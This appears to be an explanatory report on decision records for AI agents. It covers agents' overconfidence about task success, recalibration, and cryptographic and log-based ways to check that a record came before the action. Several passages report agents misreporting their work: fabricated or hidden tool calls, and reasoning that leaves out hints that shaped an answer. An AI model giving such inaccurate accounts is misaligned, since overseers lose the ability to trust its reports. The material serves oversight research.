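Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, collected estimates of the chance of success at several points in the same coding tasks. They randomly selected 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software problems that typically require changes to several files. GPT-5.2 Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the tasks, and a separate instance of the same model made the estimates.

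Before the work, this second instance could read the task and the code but couldn't run or change anything. During the work, it saw the partial attempt after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterwards, it saw the finished patch (the changes to the code). In one version of the final review, its instructions were to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

| | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
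|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

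All three models greatly overestimated their chances before starting. Gemini's estimates averaged 99%, which left almost no room to distinguish easy tasks from hard ones. GPT's and Claude's estimates also distinguished them poorly. With only 100 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the AUROC of these initial estimates runs from 0.50 to 0.75 for GPT and from 0.49 to 0.78 for Claude, so the results hardly rule out performance no better than chance (0.50).

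Seeing the finished patch didn't improve the estimates. The AUROC was slightly lower after the work than before it for all three models, though none of these differences is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer. In one task involving a browser's dark mode, the estimate before the work was 45%, and the reason given was that the agent might not know the exact name of a setting. After seeing a neat patch, the reviewer raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

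Estimates fell during the work by about the same amount whether the attempt went on to succeed or fail. Claude's average estimate dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which was below its actual success rate. An owner who stopped attempts when confidence fell would have stopped some that were going to succeed as well as some that were going to fail.

Looking for bugs lowered the estimates and reduced the calibration error, from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. GPT's estimates fell about as much on patches that worked (11 points) as on patches that didn't (12 points), so they became more pessimistic but hardly better at separating the two. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell further on the patches that failed, which would be a real improvement, but the difference could be chance. The bug search cost $0.52 per estimate, compared with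 $0.23 for an ordinary review. It also needs a finished patch, so the experiment doesn't show whether looking for flaws in a plan before acting would work as well.

### Newer models

Later studies show that newer models are still overconfident, but they used other tasks, so their figures don't establish a trend from February to November 2026.

In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models to estimate their chance of success before they acted on command-line tasks, such as configuring a server or repairing a code project. GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models with openly available weights, overestimated its success by 13 points on one benchmark and 15 on another. The other two models, both small, overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points. On one task that required a program to check users' credentials, GLM-5.2 and the small model Qwen3.5-9B both estimated an 88% chance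 of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

The gap between predicted and actual success was much larger on a much harder test. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. The researchers excluded 13, mainly because they had already been solved or had faulty statements. On the remaining 87, the model's average estimate was 61.7%, but it resolved only nine (10.3%). It was better at ranking the problems by its chance of success than at estimating that chance. Its AUROC was 0.714, though this is a rough figure because there were only nine successes. The model resolved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or higher, and 5 of the other 70.

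GLM-5.2's smaller gap may be due more to easier tasks than to better self-assessment. It solved 73% of the tasks on the easier benchmark at the first attempt, so it could have been overconfident by at most 27 points. Across these three studies, the larger models' estimates changed far less than the difficulty of the tasks. Apart from Gemini's 99%, their average estimates ranged from about 62% to 86%, while their success rates ranged from 10% to 73%.

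Newer models don't reliably rank tasks better either. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) compared three families of models on short programming tasks and found that ranking improved with general ability only among the Claude models. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) tested eight models that controlled a simulated agent doing household tasks. Forecasts of the final result improved as the work went on, but overconfidence was still common.

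Forecasting a long task is also difficult because the agent may abandon its initial plan. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tracked the stated confidence of five models through long research questions. The average AUROC was no higher than 0.60 halfway through and rose to 0.85 at the end. On one benchmark, the agents changed their line of search in 87% of attempts, and their confidence before the last change did little to predict the result. This favors forecasting one consequential action, such as starting the migration, over making a single forecast for a whole project.

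### Training a model on outcomes

Training can make the stated number more useful. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewards an agent for how well its confidence predicts the eventual result of a task. Earlier methods rewarded it for predicting whether the current step or answer was correct. The main version works as follows:

1. The agent attempts the same task six times. At every step it writes an action and its confidence, from 0 to 100, that this attempt will succeed in the end.
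2. Each attempt ends in success (Y = 1) or failure (Y = 0), and the result becomes the label for every step in that attempt.
3. Each stated confidence c, written as a fraction, earns a reward of 1 − (c − Y)². Stating 90% in an attempt that fails earns 0.19, and stating 20% earns 0.96.
4. The agent earns a little more for writing the number in the correct format. A further small term discourages it from always answering 0 or 100, or rewards it for varying its answers.
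5. The training program compares each attempt's result with the average result of the six, and each step's reward with the group's average reward. It adds the two differences.
6. It adjusts the model to make steps with high totals more likely, then moves on to new attempts.

The reward in step 3 is a proper scoring rule, so the agent gets its best expected score by stating its honest probability. If an attempt has a 30% chance of success, stating 30% scores 0.79 on average, while stating 90% scores 0.43.

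The extra term in step 4 can reward the agent for stating a confidence other than its honest one. In the simplest version, the term is 0.1 × 4c(1 − c), and the confidence with the highest expected reward is (p + 0.2) / 1.4, where p is the true chance of success. The agent would therefore maximize its expected reward by stating 18% when the true chance is 5%, and 82% when it is 95%. For a decision with rare failures, an owner using this version would have to correct the stated number.

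Hathidara tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, in text-only simulated environments. In household tasks, the calibration error over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward, while the task completion rate stayed at about 20%. Much of the improvement came from learning that success was rare. Failed attempts ran longer, so only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful ones. The agent's average stated confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%.

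Discrimination also improved with training. Before any feedback from the environment, AUROC was 0.56 for the untrained agent and 0.64 to 0.70 for the trained versions. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share from successful attempts rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. These results are encouraging for decision records, which also need an estimate at the start.

However, the gain came from recognizing which tasks the agent would fail. In comparisons between a successful and a failed attempt at the same household task, training brought no clear improvement. In text games, it brought improvement at the earliest steps, but Hathidara couldn't separate the effect of the confidence reward from the effect of writing the number more consistently. The reader of a decision record needs something closer to this harder comparison, such as whether migrating a given database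 at once is riskier than testing first. An agent may know that the database is difficult without knowing which option is riskier.

Training on recordings of earlier attempts gave larger improvements, raising the AUROC from 0.46 to 0.85 in a simulated shop. But a simple formula using only how far along an attempt was and how much the agent had written reached 0.80 there, and did better than the trained agent's confidence in the other two environments. A high AUROC over a whole attempt can therefore arise partly because long attempts are more likely to fail.

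### When the number doesn't drive the action

Even a good estimate may have little influence on what the agent does. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) gave 12 leading models questions that nobody could reliably answer, such as whether a share price would be higher in ten trading days. Each model could give a probability, search the web or decline because the outcome was unpredictable. Aggarwal counted any probability as a commitment.

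The models committed in 6.5% of cases with only the question, 14.8% with two past prices, and 54.0% with a full panel of market indicators. Between the first and last of these conditions, the average distance of their stated probabilities from 50% grew only from 4.7 to 7.7 points. Their forecasts with the full panel were worse than answering 50% every time.

The panel had nearly the same effect when its numbers were false. In a related set of cases, models committed 24.5% of the time with a few indicators, 37.6% with a full panel, and 36.8% with a full panel on which every number was false. The models differed widely. Three, all Claude models, responded strongly to the panel, two responded weakly, four never committed, and three nearly always did.

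The rise from 6.5% to 54.0% is less alarming than it sounds, because the prompt asked for a best "directional probabilistic call" and 52% is a fairly honest answer to that. If only estimates at least 15 points from 50% count as commitments, the rate with the full panel is 7.5%. The experiment is better evidence that agents choose to act for reasons their probabilities don't reflect than that they become recklessly overconfident.

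One explanation is that a language model produces the number and the choice as two pieces of text, and nothing requires it to calculate the choice from the number. It can pick an action because the task seems to call for one, then write a probability that sounds reasonable. Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Awareness*, found a similar gap between recognizing a problem and acting on it. They gave GPT-5.5 tasks that it should have declined, such as recovering eleven records when only five had ever existed. It identified the obstacle in 84.4% of cases, but it also stopped, gave the correct reason and avoided inventing a result in only 40.6% of cases.

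Other evidence suggests a closer connection between a model's stated probabilities and its decisions. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of programming contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The models' decisions were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated, but those probabilities were too high, which made the decisions worse. This experiment had explicit payoffs and Aggarwal's did not, which may explain the difference. Still, Claude Sonnet 3.5 became much more reluctant to accept contracts after some failures, even though its stated chance of success fell only a little.

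If the record also states how large a loss each outcome would cause, the software around the agent can check whether the agent's choice is consistent with its probabilities. The software can calculate each option's expected loss from the agent's own figures, and hold the action if the agent has chosen an option with a higher expected loss than another without explaining why.

The order of the fields also seems to matter. When Aggarwal told models to decide first whether the question was knowable, commitment with the full panel fell from 54.0% to 10.2%. An equally long instruction to be thorough lowered it only to 47.6%. A form that puts the uncertainty field before the choice field may therefore change the agent's choice as well as record it.

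A form that leaves no room to reason can do harm. A language model writes its answer one piece at a time, and each piece can draw on what it has already written. If the model has to give a number immediately, it does so without working through the evidence, and any reasons it adds later can't have influenced the number. Aggarwal trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter model to decline unpredictable questions and also tested them on questions they could answer from the data shown. They answered 89% to 99% of the answerable questions correctly when the format allowed reasoning, but 46% to 78% when it allowed only a decision and a probability. In the format without reasoning, the main group of versions stated an average confidence of 84% and was right 57% of the time.

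This result comes from small, specially trained models, and the two formats used partly different questions. Larger models that reason privately before they answer may be less affected. Still, putting the reasons before the probability in a decision record, with enough space for them, takes little effort.

### Who should state the probability

The acting agent should state a probability, because the record is meant to show what it believed when it chose. A second instance of the model could also give its own estimate, or software could calculate how often similar actions have succeeded (the base rate).

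*Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared these sources using four models on AppWorld, where agents carry out chores in simulated apps, and SWE-bench Verified, where they repair real software. The table shows averages over the four models.

| Source of the estimate | AppWorld: AUROC | AppWorld: calibration error | SWE-bench Verified: AUROC | SWE-bench Verified: calibration error |
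|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting agent | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| Second instance of the same model | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.23 |
| Past results, combined with the agent's estimate | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.12 |

The second instance was hardly better than the acting agent. The method in the last row finds the 50 most similar past tasks on which the agent had stated a similar confidence, and takes their success rate as a base rate. It then shows those cases to the agent, asks for a new estimate, and averages that estimate with the base rate. All these estimates came after the work, when there was more to examine, so the AUROCs are probably higher than an agent could achieve before acting. The base rate's advantage in calibration should carry over better than the other results, because a base rate doesn't depend on seeing a finished result.

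Past results need an independent judge. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the true outcomes with the model's own verdicts, the method did worse than one with no outcomes, because the model misjudged exactly those failures to which it had assigned a high chance of success. A separate AI judge with 91% accuracy preserved most of the benefit. Results from another model were also usable, though AUROC was 0.03 to 0.06 lower on five of six datasets.

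Asking several models is a weaker safeguard than it appears. In 87% of cases in Kaddour and colleagues' study, all three models agreed before a coding task on whether an attempt would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. A model may also judge another model's work more leniently than its own. In a small test with 25 tasks, Gemini gave its own patches an average 72% chance of success and GPT's 91%, while GPT gave its own 74% and Gemini's 51%.

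Asking the agent for reasons against its choice takes little extra work and has some support from research on people. Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff reported in 1980 that people judged their answers to general-knowledge questions more realistically after writing down why they might be wrong. Writing supporting reasons didn't help. The closest equivalent for agents is the bug search, which made all three models less overconfident, but there is only weak evidence that it helped any of them tell good patches from bad.

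### Correcting the number and keeping the original

Recalibration adjusts a stated probability to fit past results. The simplest method uses the agent's success rate on past actions for which it stated a similar probability. If the agent gave about a 99% chance of success to 200 comparable actions and 10 failed, the corrected figure is 95%. Platt scaling instead fits a smooth curve to past estimates and outcomes, then uses the curve to convert new estimates.

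For GPT-5.2 Codex, Platt scaling brought the calibration error of the ordinary review down to 0.01, against 0.30 for the bug search. But recalibration corrects the average estimate while leaving the estimates in the same order, so it can't improve the AUROC, which was 0.58. Someone who said "35%" about every task would also be almost perfectly calibrated on this benchmark, without knowing anything about any particular task.

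A correction may also go out of date when the developer updates the model. In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) examined whether tools that estimate a model's confidence still work on later versions, and found that training the tools on several versions helped. An owner should recheck the correction whenever the recorded model version changes.

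The record should keep the original number beside the corrected one. A reviewer needs the original to see the agent's own estimate, and the owner needs it to work out a new correction later. The record should also show which number the agent could see when it chose. If the software corrected 99% to 95%, an agent that saw the correction before choosing and still acted as if the risk were 1% made a different mistake from one that never saw it.

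### The database migration again

Suppose the agent writes that migrating at once has a 99% chance of leaving every customer record intact. The remaining 1% chance of a $20,000 failure gives an expected loss of $200. Testing first costs $400 and leaves a 0.5% chance of the same failure, for an expected loss of $500. On the agent's own figures, migrating at once is better by $300.

The two options are equally good when

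p × $20,000 = $400 + 0.005 × $20,000 = $500

which gives p = 2.5%. (The complete record gave 2.2% because it assumed that a test removes nine tenths of the risk, whatever that risk is. Here the risk after a test stays at 0.5%.) The agent's choice is therefore right only if the true chance of success is above 97.5%. Being overconfident by two percentage points is enough to make it wrong.

Two of the 40 similar migrations in the log failed, which gives a base rate of 5%. The table shows how the choice depends on the source of the estimate. The middle row is a simple average of the agent's figure and the base rate.

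| Source of the estimate | Chance of failure | Migrate at once | Test first | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own statement | 1% | $200 | $500 | Migrate at once |
| Average of the two | 3% | $600 | $500 | Test first |
| Base rate | 5% | $1,000 | $500 | Test first |

With only two failures in the log, the 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate runs from about 0.6% to 17%, so the log alone doesn't rule out the agent's 1%. The agent may also know that this database has no mismatched data types, the cause of both failures. That would be a good reason to state a risk below the base rate, and a reviewer could check it. If the agent gives no such reason, 5% is the better starting point, and the agent should run the test.

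## Checking that the record is early, complete and true

A 5% estimate of failure helps a reviewer only if the agent wrote it down before the migration started, because one written on Monday, after the damage came to light, would only be an excuse. The reviewer therefore has to check that the record existed before the action took effect, that it covers everything relevant that the agent did and read, and that the stated reasons are the ones that influenced the choice. The reviewer can verify the first fairly easily with cryptography, and much of the second with independent logs. The third is much harder to verify, because the available tests show how a model usually behaves and can't confirm the reasons in a particular record.

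### Hashes, signatures, chains and timestamps

SHA-256, a widely used cryptographic hash function, turns a text of any length into a 64-character code called a hash. Changing "5%" to "4%" in a decision record produces a completely different hash, and no publicly known method can find two texts with the same hash. If the agent sends the hash of its record to an auditor at 14:10 on Saturday, the auditor can confirm on Monday that the record hasn't changed since then, without having read it on Saturday. A hash stored next to the record proves much less, because anyone who can rewrite the record can also replace the hash.

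A signer computes a digital signature from a text and a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly that text, but not when. The key's owner could write a record on Monday, date it the previous Saturday and sign it.

In a hash chain, each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone alters entry 40, its hash no longer matches the copy in entry 41, and updating entry 41 to match breaks the link with entry 42. The chain therefore locks in the order of its own entries and exposes edits, but only if an outsider holds a recent hash. Otherwise the log's owner could recompute the whole chain.

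An independent timestamping service receives the hash of a record, adds the time, and signs both. This proves that the record existed by then. The service receives only the hash, so the owner can keep the record confidential.

| Method | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash held by an outsider | The text hasn't changed since the outsider received the hash | Who wrote it |
| Signature | Someone with a particular key signed this text | When they signed it |
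| Hash chain | The order of the log's entries, and no edits before the last hash an outsider holds | Whether an entry came before an event outside the log |
| Outside timestamp | The record existed by a certain time | Whether the action came later |

Each of these methods covers only the record, so none of them alone shows that the record came before the migration. The reviewer also needs evidence of when the migration began, and something that connects the record to the migration.

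### Two records that agree

The draft *Signed Decision Records for Agent Authorization* (Bradley B, 2026) addresses the problem of proving that a record was made before the action. Its decision record is a signed statement from the software that allows or refuses an agent's actions. The record contains no options or probabilities, but the timing problem is the same.

Suppose an agent migrates the database at 14:12. Its record identifies the migration script by a hash, and the database server's log contains the same hash. The match shows that both entries describe the same migration, which B calls correspondence. But the hashes would also match if the agent had written its record after the migration. To establish precedence, that is, that the record came first, a reviewer needs either one observer who saw both the decision and its effect, or two records of the same operation and a trusted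 mechanism that fixes their order.

One such mechanism makes the action depend on a value that didn't exist before the decision. For the database, it could work like this:

1. At 14:10 the agent sends its finished record to a gatekeeper, a separate program that the agent can't alter.
2. The gatekeeper computes the record's hash, adds a serial number and an expiry time, and signs all three. The signed result is the single-use value.
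3. The agent passes the value to the migration tool along with its command.
4. The tool checks the signature, the expiry time and whether anyone has already used that serial number. It then marks the number as used and starts the migration.
5. The tool includes the value in its own log entry.
6. On Monday the reviewer computes the hash of the agent's record and compares it with the hash inside the value in the tool's log.

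If the hashes match, the record existed before the tool started, because the tool couldn't start without the value and the gatekeeper couldn't make the value without the record's hash. This argument doesn't depend on any clock.

B requires only that nobody can predict the value, so a random number would also work. But the gatekeeper would then need a trustworthy note of which record the number belonged to, because someone could later swap the record without changing the number. Building the value from the record's hash avoids this problem.

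The value has to be single-use because otherwise one record could cover any number of actions. The agent could record its reasons for migrating the customer database, then reuse the value to migrate the billing database too. The value also has to expire because the method proves the order of two events but not the time between them. Otherwise, a value from Saturday might still work a month later, when the agent's estimate was out of date.

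B wants deadlines to follow from a rule that the parties state in advance, so that others can judge whether they are reasonable. For the migration, the rule could be the end of the maintenance window minus the expected length of the work:

06:00 − 3 hours = 03:00 on Sunday

A deadline that is too short can also make normal operation look like repeated violations. B's draft mentions a measurement in which one such deadline cut off about three quarters of long-running work.

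The proof works only if the tool cannot start without a value. If the gatekeeper's decision is only advisory, the agent can migrate first and ask for permission afterwards. B therefore requires each record to disclose whether the software that made it also enforces the decision. If one company controls the gatekeeper, the tool and both logs, it could recreate all of them after a failure. An owner who only wants to check its own agent may not mind this, but a customer or an insurer should want an outsider to hold the gatekeeper's key or to timestamp the tool's log as the migration begins.

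B's other route uses independent timestamps for both the record and the action. An outside timestamp of 14:10 proves that the agent's record existed by then. The server's log says the migration started at 14:12, but nothing outside the server confirms this, and if it really started at 14:05, the record may have been made afterwards. The server therefore has to get an outside timestamp at the moment the migration starts. If it gets one ten minutes late, the migration will appear to have started later than it did, and a record made after the start may appear to have been made before it. The single-use value is better where the owner can change the tool. Timestamps are easier to add to a service that belongs to someone else, but only if its owner cooperates.

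When neither route is available, B requires the record to state that it shows only correspondence. This rule is sensible because a reviewer who sees matching hashes and valid signatures can easily assume they prove more. B's draft offers reasoning and experience from running one authorization system. It reports no experiment, but the argument about order doesn't depend on one.

### The standing of the drafts

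B's document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) propose a broader design in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, last revised on September 7. Both are individual drafts that expire within six months, and neither is an IETF standard.

Both also belong to an effort to form an IETF working group named AUDIT. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, asked for a session to discuss the proposed group, and the IETF declined the request on July 6. AUDIT later got a "birds of a feather" session, which tests whether there is enough interest and agreement to start a group, at the IETF meeting in San Francisco on November 14–20. The agenda set aside 30 minutes to discuss the group's scope and charter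 and allowed no presentations of draft solutions. Flanagan (2026) mentions the session in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, an account of the meeting published on December 1. Creating a working group requires a later decision by the IETF's leadership. An owner who wants precedence now would have to build it from existing tools.

### Comparing the agent's account with an independent log

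A record written before the agent acts may still be false or incomplete. The agent may list a migration guide as "read in full" without having opened it, or omit a command that failed. To find such errors and omissions, a reviewer needs a log that the agent didn't write.

Kühlewind and Birkholz propose that each party record its own behavior. The user's software records requests and approvals, the agent records its decisions and actions, and outside services record what they carried out. A shared identifier connects these entries. In their example, a user asks an agent to book a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be canceled. With only the first agent's account, the user can't tell which of the three agents was at fault.

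Their design also keeps the record store logically separate from the agent, because an agent's own log is weak evidence to a third party. It can optionally add attestation, which provides evidence of where a record came from and what produced it, and a transparency log, which issues receipts that make it hard to deny later that the record existed.

Vispute and Kadam describe a way to compare accounts of an agent's activity within one system. Their Agent Execution Record includes the agent's own list of the tools it called, and three separate programs log the same activity. The first copies every request and reply between the agent and its tools. The second logs each command before it runs, and the third records which files the agent creates, changes or deletes in its folders. The agent can read these logs but can't change them.

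After the agent finishes, a fourth program compares the agent's account with the logs. It looks for calls that appear in only one of them, then checks whether the tool names and inputs match. Comparing inputs can catch an agent that reports searching the Montreal region when its request named Ashburn. The program then writes a fidelity score from 0 to 1, based on five measures: coverage of tool calls, coverage of commands, the rate of matching tool names, the rate of fabricated calls and the rate of hidden ones.

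Suppose the independent logs contain 50 calls from a migration, and the agent's account lists 49, of which 48 match.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 48 / 50 | 96% |
| Hidden calls | 2 / 50 | 4% |
| Fabricated calls | 1 / 49 | 2% |

Even with these good rates, the fabricated call could be the one in which the agent supposedly restored the backup as a trial. The reviewer could then no longer rely on the backup working, and a failure could cost far more than $20,000. A reviewer should read each mismatch, because a single score doesn't show which calls mattered. Vispute and Kadam name the parts of the score but give no formula for combining them. They plan to measure average fidelity and see whether it falls on more complex investigations, but have not yet reported any scores.

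*Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* (Carl Berdahl and colleagues, 2019) compared emergency physicians' notes with what observers saw and recorded during 180 patient visits by nine physicians in training. When the notes listed a body system, such as the heart or the digestive system, as one the physician had asked about, audio recordings confirmed it in 755 of 1,961 cases (38.5%). When the notes listed a system as examined, the observers confirmed it in 760 of 1,429 cases (53.2%).

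Some of the unconfirmed entries may have been true. A physician can learn about a symptom from an earlier note, or examine a patient's skin with a glance that an observer wouldn't notice. Nine trainees are also a small group, and payment rules that rewarded fuller notes may have contributed to the gap. Still, observers' mistakes seem unlikely to explain such a wide gap. Decision records could have the same problem, because a form with many required fields is easy to fill in without doing the work it describes.

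Independent logs are much better for checking some fields of a decision record than others. They can show whether the agent opened version 3.2 of the migration guide, when the backup finished, and which script the agent ran. Like any trace, they can't show which options the agent considered. They also can't verify the probability it recorded, though they can show whether it had looked up the 40 earlier migrations it says it based that figure on.

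A log of actions also omits decisions not to act. If the agent considers the migration and decides to wait a week, the migration tool logs nothing, just as if the agent had never considered it. B would record the decision itself, including any refusal, and would add an entry whenever the work enters a new state, such as waiting for approval. If no entry follows "waiting for approval", readers can take the silence as someone's claim that the work is still waiting, but not as evidence that anyone is making progress.

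### Five conditions for an audit

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists five dimensions of what an auditor needs to reach a defensible verdict about an agent's action. The table applies them to the database migration.

| Dimension | Auditor's question | Evidence in the migration |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The command, its settings and its result |
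| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Any failed first attempt, retry or request for approval |
| Policy checkability | Is it possible to tell whether the agent followed the rules? | An entry for each fact that a rule depends on |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The chain from the owner's request to the agent and the tool |
| Evidence integrity | Is the evidence trustworthy? | Protection against later changes |

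Most of the dimensions have numerical measures. For instance, one measure of action recoverability is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log, and another is how many of the necessary details the log keeps. A log that contains every database call but omits the queries would score high on the first and low on the second.

Policy checkability is the property most directly relevant to decision records. Nian and colleagues allow three results when an auditor checks a rule: the agent complied, the agent broke the rule, or the log has too little information to tell. They prove that if a rule depends on a field missing from all the relevant entries, the result is always the third, however many events the log contains. For example, an owner might require agents to compare at least two options before any irreversible change. If the log has no field for rejected options, an auditor can't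 tell from the log whether an agent followed that rule.

Nian and colleagues rate evidence integrity from 0 to 3. Level 0 has no protection, level 1 prevents anyone from deleting or reordering entries, level 2 adds a hash chain, and level 3 adds signatures. Even level 3 doesn't prove that an entry was written before the action it describes, since an owner can chain and sign it afterward. An agent could also do well on all five of the framework's dimensions without ever recording an alternative or a probability, because the framework covers actions and rules, and a poor decision often breaks no rule.

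The paper draws on three sets of measurements, none of which scores an agent on all five dimensions. For the first, a program scanned the code of six well-known open-source agent projects and reported 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. Of all the findings, 64% involved tools that accept unchecked input from the model. Nian and colleagues accept that these findings measure security, not auditability. They argue that a project without basic protections is unlikely to produce trustworthy logs, which is plausible but indirect.

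The second set is more useful for decision records because it covers a program that intercepts each tool call before it runs, like the gatekeeper in the database example. The program checked each call against rules and wrote a signed, hash-chained entry. Over 1,000 calls, this added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. The delay is negligible, since a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. These figures exclude the time the agent spends writing down its options and reasons, which would be much longer than the time needed to sign them. The program blocked all 48 attacks that the researchers had selected and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

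One method helps an auditor work out which agent wrote which part of a text when logs are missing, by hiding statistical signals in the text that each agent generates. In the main tests, it attributed 82% to 87% of the text's tokens (words or parts of words) correctly. With every agent's identifying details removed, it still attributed 22% to 24% correctly at the level of whole agents, compared with 0% to 4% for other methods. This may help an auditor assign responsibility, but it can't recover an option or a probability that no agent wrote down.

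### Testing whether a reason is faithful

A stated reason is faithful if it influenced the choice. A reason can be accurate and sensible without being faithful. For example, an agent that always tests migrations first might say that it did so because two of 40 similar migrations failed. That may be a correct reading of the log and a good argument for testing, but it didn't influence the choice, because the agent would have tested anyway.

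Independent logs can expose some false explanations. In Vispute and Kadam's example, an agent writes that it wants to rule out a network fault but never runs a network check, so the mismatch is obvious. If the agent does run the check, the logs can't show whether it did so for the reason it gave.

To test for faithfulness, researchers change one consideration, run the model again, and check whether its choice changes and whether its stated reasons mention that consideration. In the migration case, a tester could change the log to show no failures instead of two and keep everything else the same.

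| | The reasons mention the failures | The reasons don't mention the failures |
|---|---|---|
| **The choice changes** | Evidence that the reason is faithful | The failures influenced the choice, but the agent left them out |
| **The choice stays the same** | The failures may not have mattered, despite the stated reason | No sign of a problem |

Each version of the input needs many runs, because a model can make different choices when given the same input twice. If an agent tests first in 90 of 100 runs when the log contains two failures, and in 88 of 100 when it contains none, the failures have little or no effect on its choice, even if it cites them every time. If it tests first in only 30 of the 100 runs without failures, they have a large effect.

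The bottom-left result needs careful interpretation. An agent may have two reasons to test, each sufficient on its own, so removing one does not change its choice. The change may also be too small to affect the choice. With three failures in the log instead of two, the estimated risk rises from 5% to 7.5%, and a sensible agent still tests. A tester should therefore look for a change in the stated probability as well as in the choice.

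A decision record makes this kind of check easier because it includes what would change the choice. In the complete record for the migration, one such threshold is a failure cost of about $8,900. A reviewer can rerun the decision with a failure cost of $5,000, which makes migrating at once the better choice. If the agent still tests first in nearly every run and still justifies the test by its lower expected loss, its stated reason is probably not what drives the choice.

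### What the tests have found

Language models often explain their answers without mentioning things that influenced them. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the correct answer was always option A, which drew the models toward A on new questions. The researchers also tried other biasing cues. Of the 426 explanations they read for answers that followed a bias, only one mentioned it.

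Models that write out long reasoning before they answer have the same problem. In 2025, Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of them in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked each multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint and once with one, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored one answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, its reasoning acknowledged the hint 25% of the time on average for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1.

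Both models mentioned the hints less often on harder questions. Their unfaithful explanations were also longer on average than their faithful ones, so a reviewer shouldn't trust an explanation more because it is long and looks careful. Training a model to get more answers right made its explanations more faithful at first, but faithfulness leveled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

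These figures don't mean that most decision records would be false, because a hint about the answer is unrelated to the subject of the question and a model can follow it without reasoning. A record of failed migrations, by contrast, is an obvious thing for an agent to cite. Later in 2025, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, repeated the experiment with hints too complicated for a model to use without working through them. The models' reasoning then nearly always showed that they had used the hint. This suggests that an agent's explanations are more reliable when its choice requires a calculation, such as of expected loss, than when it doesn't.

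Unfaithful explanations also occur without any hint, though more rarely. Iván Arcuschin, Jett Janiak and colleagues showed this in another 2025 paper, *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They asked models whether one thing was larger or earlier than another, then reversed the question in a separate conversation. A model that answers yes both times, with a reasonable-sounding argument for each, is probably fitting its arguments to an answer it was already biased toward. The researchers found such patterns in 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o mini and 7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but in only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned before answering.

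Claude 3.7 Sonnet looks unreliable in one experiment and almost perfectly consistent in the other because the experiments test for different failures. Its arguments rarely contradicted each other, but they often left out something that had influenced the model. Omissions are harder for a reviewer to detect than contradictions, because nothing in the explanation looks wrong.

In December 2025, OpenAI researchers published *Monitoring Monitorability*, a broader set of tests. Some change one feature of a task and check whether a second model can detect that feature's influence on the first. The second model did considerably better when it could read the first model's reasoning than when it saw only the actions and answers, and longer reasoning generally helped. An owner who can save the agent's reasoning should therefore keep it with the decision record, which is shorter and gives a reviewer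 less to examine.

Aggarwal's experiment with market forecasts is a partial test of the same kind, on newer models. The models committed to a forecast about as often when every indicator was false, so their decision to commit seems to have depended more on having a panel of indicators than on what it showed. If a model cited particular indicators to explain why it committed, that explanation might have been unfaithful, although the numbers could still have affected which way it forecast.

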